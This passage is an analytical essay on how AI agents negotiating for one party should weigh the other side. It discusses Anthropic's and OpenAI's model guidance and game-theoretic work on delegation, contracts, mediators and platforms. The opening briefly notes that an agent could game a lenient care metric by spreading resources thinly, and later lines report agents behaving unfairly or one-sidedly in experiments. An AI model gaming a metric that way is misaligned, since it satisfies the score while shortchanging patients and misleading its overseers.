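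The scoring is also lenient, because a need counts as met if the patient receives any amount of the resource. One hour of nursing counts as much as adequate care, so an agent could raise the minimum by spreading resources thinly. The models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, are now old, and newer ones may follow such guidance more closely.

*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) describes experiments by Mouri Zadeh Khaki and Choi in which unfair behaviour went together with prompts to maximise rewards aggressively. Having a third party enforce fairness norms reduced the violations but did not end them. In the employees' market, by contrast, requests for hard bargaining had no significant effect, perhaps because they were mostly about negotiating style.

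## Should an agent acting for one person weigh the other side's share?

Suppose a landlord and a tenant each use an AI agent to negotiate a rent. The landlord would accept anything above $900 a month and the tenant would pay up to $1,100, so they have $200 to divide. The tenant's agent could try to get all of it for the tenant, as long as it stays honest and within the law. It could voluntarily give the landlord's gain some weight. Or it could bargain only for the tenant, under rules that limit how badly either side can do. People who care about fairness could favour any of these arrangements, because they disagree mainly about where fairness should come from.

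### Loyal representation

In common-law countries, people who act for others, such as lawyers and estate agents, owe their clients loyalty. They must follow lawful instructions, take reasonable care, keep the client's secrets and not profit at the client's expense. They owe the other side far less, and their main duty is not to defraud it. These duties show what a client can reasonably expect from a representative, though they bind people rather than software.

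The best argument for holding an AI agent to the same standard is that the principal pays for the agent's generosity. A tenant who wants to be generous can tell the agent so. An agent that is generous without instructions gives away the tenant's money, usually without knowing who needs it more, since the landlord may be a property company or a pensioner with one spare flat. The landlord also already has an advocate. If the tenant's agent splits its weight equally between the two sides and the landlord's agent puts all of its weight on the landlord, the landlord's gain gets three times as much total weight as the tenant's.

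How honest a loyal agent should be is a separate choice. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to the other side, but the official commentary doesn't normally count a claim about how far a client will go as a statement of fact. A human lawyer can therefore say that the tenant won't pay more than $950, even if the tenant would. An AI agent with a stricter standard could decline to discuss the limit but couldn't give a false one, so it would probably get a worse deal against a negotiator who bluffs.

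Loyal representation is much less attractive when one side has a better agent. In Anthropic's employee market, people with the weaker agent got worse prices and hardly noticed. Loyalty also doesn't help people who have no agent in the negotiation.

### Concern for both sides

Someone who didn't know whether they would be the landlord or the tenant might well want both agents to be considerate. Suppose two hard bargainers split the $200 evenly on average but fail to agree one time in ten, so each averages $90. Two considerate agents always agree and get $100 each. A considerate agent that meets a hard bargainer gets $60, and the hard bargainer gets $140.

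A developer whose model represented everyone could secure the $100. But the four numbers form a prisoner's dilemma, so each principal does better with a hard bargainer, whichever kind of agent the other side uses. If half the market used considerate agents, their users would average $80 and everyone else would average $115. Customers would presumably notice eventually and switch to hard bargainers. The considerate agents could avoid this by recognising each other and bargaining hard with the rest, which would give their users an average of $95 and everyone else $90.

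It is harder to answer supporters of built-in concern when they argue that a developer can't avoid influencing the split, as the one-sided deals between Qwen agents suggest. If training tilts the split anyway, the developer might as well aim for a defensible tilt.

 

A weaker kind of concern for the other side costs the principal almost nothing. If two leases are equally good for the tenant, the tenant's agent can propose the one that is better for the landlord. It can also look for trades that help both, such as a longer lease for a lower rent. This keeps a loyal agent from needlessly costing the landlord money, but it doesn't settle how to divide the $200.

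### Loyal agents under shared rules

When a rule binds both sides, neither loses out by being the only considerate one. If a rent tribunal or a letting platform caps the rent at $1,000, the tenant's agent and the landlord's agent can each bargain as hard as they like, and neither has to trust the other.

Rawls similarly applied the difference principle to society's main institutions and left people free to pursue their own aims within them. He did so partly because nobody can foresee the combined effect of millions of separate deals, even if each one seems fair. Likewise, neither of the two agents here can tell how one lease affects the worst-off tenants in the city, whereas a government can observe rents and incomes and pay a housing allowance.

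The parallel is limited because, on most readings, a platform's rules are not part of the basic structure. The proposal therefore borrows Rawls's division of labour but not the difference principle itself. The philosopher G. A. Cohen also objected to that division. He asked why talented people hold out for higher pay in their own choices if they really accept that inequalities must benefit the worst off. A critic could ask the same about a principal who votes for fair rules and then sends the hardest bargainer available.

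If institutions belong to the basic structure because of how deeply they affect people's lives, a model that negotiates for hundreds of millions of people might be part of that structure too. Its trained dispositions would then be among the rules that need justifying, and the proposal to build in concern for the other side would overlap with the proposal to make institutions fair.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

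Anthropic's guidance is close to loyal representation, with some concern for the other side. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes principals, for whom Claude acts, from people whose interests it should only give weight to, such as third parties in a conversation. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party but not represent their interests. Ethics, including honesty, generally takes priority over helpfulness, so a principal can't simply order Claude to lie about the condition of a flat.

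In the January 2026 constitution, Askell and colleagues don't give a number for how much weight the other side's interests should get. They mostly prefer judgment to fixed rules, but they accept that rules make more sense where a lack of firm commitments would give people a reason to manipulate the model. Bargaining seems to be such a case, because counterparts would soon learn to claim hardship if Claude made concessions to whoever described the most.

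The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, sets out a chain of command that ranks the company's instructions above developers' and developers' above users' (OpenAI, 2025). It gives no authority to quoted text or tool outputs, so an agent should treat an offer or demand that arrives in either form as information to consider, not as an order.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, explains why the company doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. If OpenAI trained them to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone. This is a strong argument for loyal representation, although a developer that trains its model to ignore the other side's share also takes a moral position.

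OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the company reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Equal division between parties is not among them. Care is the value closest to Anthropic's guidance. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following social and professional norms. Professional negotiators normally represent their own side, so the two companies' guidance probably leads to similar conduct in most deals.

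The new version also covers secrets. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes a user who asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT knows from another conversation that the user is pregnant, but it should not mention this. The same discretion would keep a tenant's $1,100 limit private.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command essentially unchanged. Some changes reduce the emphasis on other people. OpenAI removed language about kindness and a section on loving humanity, and users can now explicitly override the principle that the model should control side effects, though this may make little practical difference. Mowshowitz also notes a new rule against using delegation to get around a prohibition, so a model that may not deceive a landlord presumably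 may not hire another agent to do so.

Both documents describe intended behavior, and Anthropic and OpenAI each acknowledge that their models don't always match it. The bargaining experiments suggest that training leaves models with tendencies that neither document mentions.

### Two ways for delegation to fail

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a way to analyse loyalty and cooperation separately. In a delegation game, only the agents act, but their actions determine two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for their principals. Things can go wrong through a failure of control, where an agent doesn't do what its principal wants, or a failure of cooperation, where the agents work badly together.

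In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beachfront 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers the value for each car by 3 on the motorway or by 2 on the beachfront. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3.

Now suppose the first car's passenger actually prefers the beachfront, valuing it at 6 and the motorway at 2, but both cars take the motorway. The passengers then get −1 and 3. If the first car had its passenger's preferences, it would take the beachfront and both passengers would get 6, so better control is enough here. If both passengers prefer the motorway, control is already perfect, but they still get 3 each. If one car took the beachfront instead, one passenger would get 6 and the other 2.

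Whether that last case is a failure depends on the welfare function. Sourbut and colleagues use the average, which would be 4 instead of 3 if the cars took different roads. Under maximin, 3 each is the best available outcome, so the case is not a failure.

The framework divides control and cooperation further, into what the agents want and how well they pursue it.

- Individual alignment is how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
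- Individual capability is how close an agent comes to its best reply, by its own objective, given what the others do.
- Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's total.
- Collective capability is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best possible outcome the agents manage to close.

To measure individual alignment, we shift and rescale both sets of payoffs so that each has an average of 0 and a length of 1. Alignment is then 1 − d/2, where d is the distance between the two rescaled sets. The table applies this formula and the matching one for collective alignment to the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the principals care only about their own payoffs.

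| Objective of both agents | Alignment with own principal | Alignment with each other | Each principal gets | If the other agent becomes selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward sharing, w = 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 3 | 0 |
| Maximin | 0.33 | 1.00 | 3 or 1 | 1 |

Two uncorrelated objectives would score 0.29, so a maximin agent ranks the four outcomes almost independently of its principal's preferences. Yet two principals with maximin agents can get 3 each, while two with perfectly loyal agents get 1 each. The score is low partly because it counts outcomes that two maximin agents would never reach. Sourbut and colleagues include all outcomes on purpose, because which ones the agents reach also depends on their capabilities.

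They prove that perfect control can leave principals almost as badly off as possible. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 101, 100, 1 and 0, for example, two loyal and fully rational agents get 1 each instead of 100. Similar preferences don't guarantee a good outcome either. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Their interests nearly coincide, with a collective alignment above 0.9, but each gains by naming a number just below the other's, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

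Selfish agents can still do well if their collective capability is high. If an enforceable contract lets two of them cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, each principal gets 3 and individual alignment stays at 1. Shared rules like this raise collective capability without reducing each agent's loyalty to its principal, while building in concern for the other side raises collective alignment but reduces that loyalty.

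Even agents with perfect scores for loyalty and capability can settle on a division their principals wouldn't have chosen. Suppose the principals can get either 6 and 2 or 3 and 7, and the first agent's payoffs are three times its principal's. Each agent ranks the two outcomes as its principal does. But if the agents maximise the sum of their own payoffs, they pick 6 and 2, because 18 + 2 is more than 9 + 7, although 3 and 7 gives the principals a higher total. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such agents reach an outcome that can't be improved for one principal without harming another. If the agents' payoffs are also on the same relative scale as the principals', they are certain to reach the principals' highest total. Otherwise, they reach it only by luck. The researchers describe the choice of scale as a notion of fairness.

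In simulations of randomly generated games, principals did better as each of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, perhaps because coordination is easy in games with only about ten outcomes. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from limited data. To estimate capability, an observer has to see the agents act both alone and together, and a company would struggle to arrange that with a competitor's agent.

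### Sending an agent with different goals

Delegation games take each principal's agent as given. Principals can also choose their agents for the effect on the other side, which economists call strategic delegation. Sourbut and colleagues trace the idea to John Vickers's 1985 work but don't analyse it.

In the earlier market, two sellers have no costs and the price is 100 minus the total quantity. If both agents maximise profit, each sells 33.3 units and earns 1,111. If one owner, who still cares only about profit, instead tells its agent to maximise its own profit minus the rival's, that agent sells 50 units whatever the rival does. A profit-maximising rival that knows this cuts its sales to 25 units.

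| | Rival's agent maximises profit | Rival's agent maximises its lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Own agent maximises profit** | 1,111 and 1,111 | 625 and 1,250 |
| **Own agent maximises its lead** | 1,250 and 625 | 0 and 0 |

This has the structure of Chicken. If the owners can choose the weight their agents place on the rival's profit, they settle on −1/3, and each earns 938. Competing to be more aggressive leaves both owners worse off, though buyers gain from the lower price.

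The tactic works only if the rival knows about the new objective. Otherwise, the rival still sells 33.3 units, the price falls to 16.7, and the aggressive seller earns only 833, less than its owner would have earned with an ordinary agent.

In other situations, a selfish principal gains by sending an agent that is visibly kinder. An agent that cares about its partner can lead a selfish partner to cooperate in a stag hunt, and one that returns cooperation can persuade a selfish first mover to cooperate in a sequential prisoner's dilemma. When sellers set prices instead of quantities, an agent known to be reluctant to undercut its rival can raise both sellers' profits, at the buyers' expense. When the other side makes the offer, a principal gains from an agent that visibly resents a small share. Strategic delegation therefore favours whichever disposition, fair or selfish, makes the other side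 respond in a way that benefits the principal.

AI agents could be easier to predict than human agents because their developers publish how they should behave, but a published document doesn't reveal a principal's private prompt. A principal who has benefited from a reputation for returning cooperation can still tell the agent to defect at the last moment. For the other side to rely on an agent's objective, someone would have to verify it and prevent the principal from changing it during the deal.

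### When the stronger party can leave

A fairness objective, even if perfectly verified, helps only if both parties agree to use it. Suppose two parties can produce 100 together, and a scheme gives them 50 each. The first could get 70 elsewhere and the second only 10. The first leaves, and the second, whom the scheme was meant to protect, gets 10 instead of 50.

Both would gain from some agreement, because 100 is more than 80. Kalai's equal-gains solution would give them 80 and 20. A solution that made the lowest result as high as possible, while still giving the first party a reason to agree, would give them just over 70 and just under 30. For a designer who cares about the worst-off party, this last solution is better than an equal split, which the first party would reject.

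Larger groups can break up in stages. Suppose five parties would get 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 alone, and working together raises a group's total by 10%. An equal split gives each of the five 55, so the two strongest leave. The other three would then get 33 each, so the party with 50 leaves. The last two would get 22 each, so the party with 30 leaves too.

A more cautious scheme could give the whole gain of 25 to the two weakest members, bringing them to 32.5 each and keeping the others where they were. No member would do better by leaving on their own, but the three strongest could leave together, keep their own 10% gain, and share 231 instead of 210. In this example, the only division that no member or group has a reason to abandon gives everyone 10% more than they had, which raises the weakest from 10 to 11.

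Parties may accept more equality if they commit before they know how strong they will be. If each party in the first example had an equal chance of getting the alternative worth 70 or the one worth 10, staying outside the agreement would be worth 40 on average, and the equal split would be worth 50. The agreement would still have to bind whichever party turned out to be stronger. Companies that expect to be buyers one month and sellers the next are roughly in this position, which is a real-world version of the veil of ignorance.

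### Contracts and mediators

An enforceable contract to share rewards can make cooperation worthwhile even for agents that each serve only one person. Since both sides must sign, the contract can't leave either with less than it would get without one.

Contracts can also contain fairness terms. Suppose a part costs its supplier $40, is worth $80 to the buyer and sells for $60, so each side gains $20. If the cost rises to $55, the supplier gains only $5. A clause that resets the price to split the gains equally would raise it to $67.50 and give each side $12.50. If the cost fell to $25 instead, the clause would lower the price to $52.50 and give each side $27.50. Without the clause, the supplier would gain $35 and the buyer $20.

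If both changes in cost are equally likely, the clause leaves each side's average gain at $20 and raises the lowest possible gain from $5 to $12.50. But it shifts risk to the buyer, whose gain was a steady $20 before. A buyer might want a discount for that, or might accept it to keep the supplier in business. The clause also gives the supplier a reason to overstate its costs, so its value depends on the quality of the audit.

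A mediator is a program that acts for any agent that chooses to join. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate for both agents if both join, and defect for the one that joins if only one does. If the other agent joins, an agent gets a payoff of 3 by joining and at most 1 by staying out. If the other agent stays out, joining is as good as defecting. A selfish agent therefore never does worse by joining than by staying out, and it needs to trust only the mediator, not the other agent.

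Mediators work less well in Chicken. To discourage drivers from staying out, the mediator has to threaten a crash, which would give its own member 0 when swerving would have given it 1. An agent that expects the other to stay out is therefore better off not joining. A mediator trained to raise the lowest expected result, as in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators*, also can't keep a party that has a better alternative, because joining is voluntary.

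### Voluntary federations

Principals could also form a federation whose agents cooperate with each other and defend themselves against outsiders. Suppose agents meet at random for one round of the prisoner's dilemma, where members defect against outsiders and outsiders always defect. If a share f of the agents are members, a member gets 3 from another member and 1 from an outsider, or 1 + 2f on average. An outsider always gets 1. Members average more than outsiders however small the federation is, so this is one of the few arrangements that could grow from a very small start.

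A federation needs reliable proof of membership, because an impostor gets 5 from each member it fools. It also needs benefits that members can keep to themselves. In Cleanup, a federation that cleans the river can't stop outsiders from eating the apples. And if members' alternatives differ greatly, dividing the benefits equally could make members leave one after another, as in the group of five.

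A federation of competing sellers would simply be a cartel. Fairness among members is no evidence of fairness to the people they deal with.

### Platform rules and agent quality

A platform can impose its rules on everyone who trades there, so it has more power over strong parties than a voluntary scheme does. That power lasts only while leaving is hard. If the platform takes too much from its strongest users, a competitor may recruit them. But if nobody can leave, the platform may write rules that mainly benefit itself.

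A rule that looks even-handed can still waste gains when loyal agents use it. Suppose a buyer and a seller submit sealed bids and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's bid is higher. The buyer's value and the seller's cost are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. In the standard equilibrium, buyers bid low and sellers bid high, so they trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, and they lose about 16% of the possible gains. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary rule can do better in this case without outside money, because each side can profit from hiding what it knows.

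Simpler rules that don't require a platform to measure anyone's welfare may be more useful. A platform can ban false statements about goods, require agents to disclose whom they represent, and give people time to review a deal before it binds them.

It could also guarantee everyone a reasonably good agent, which would address the gap between users of stronger and weaker models in Anthropic's market. A wealthy principal could still bring a better agent unless the platform required everyone to use the same one, and differences in outside options would remain.

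Equal quality doesn't ensure equal results either. In deals between two Qwen agents, buyers got a 91% share. Before offering a standard agent, a platform could have it negotiate against itself and publish the average split between the two roles. A tenant could then at least find out whether the free agent tends to favour landlords.
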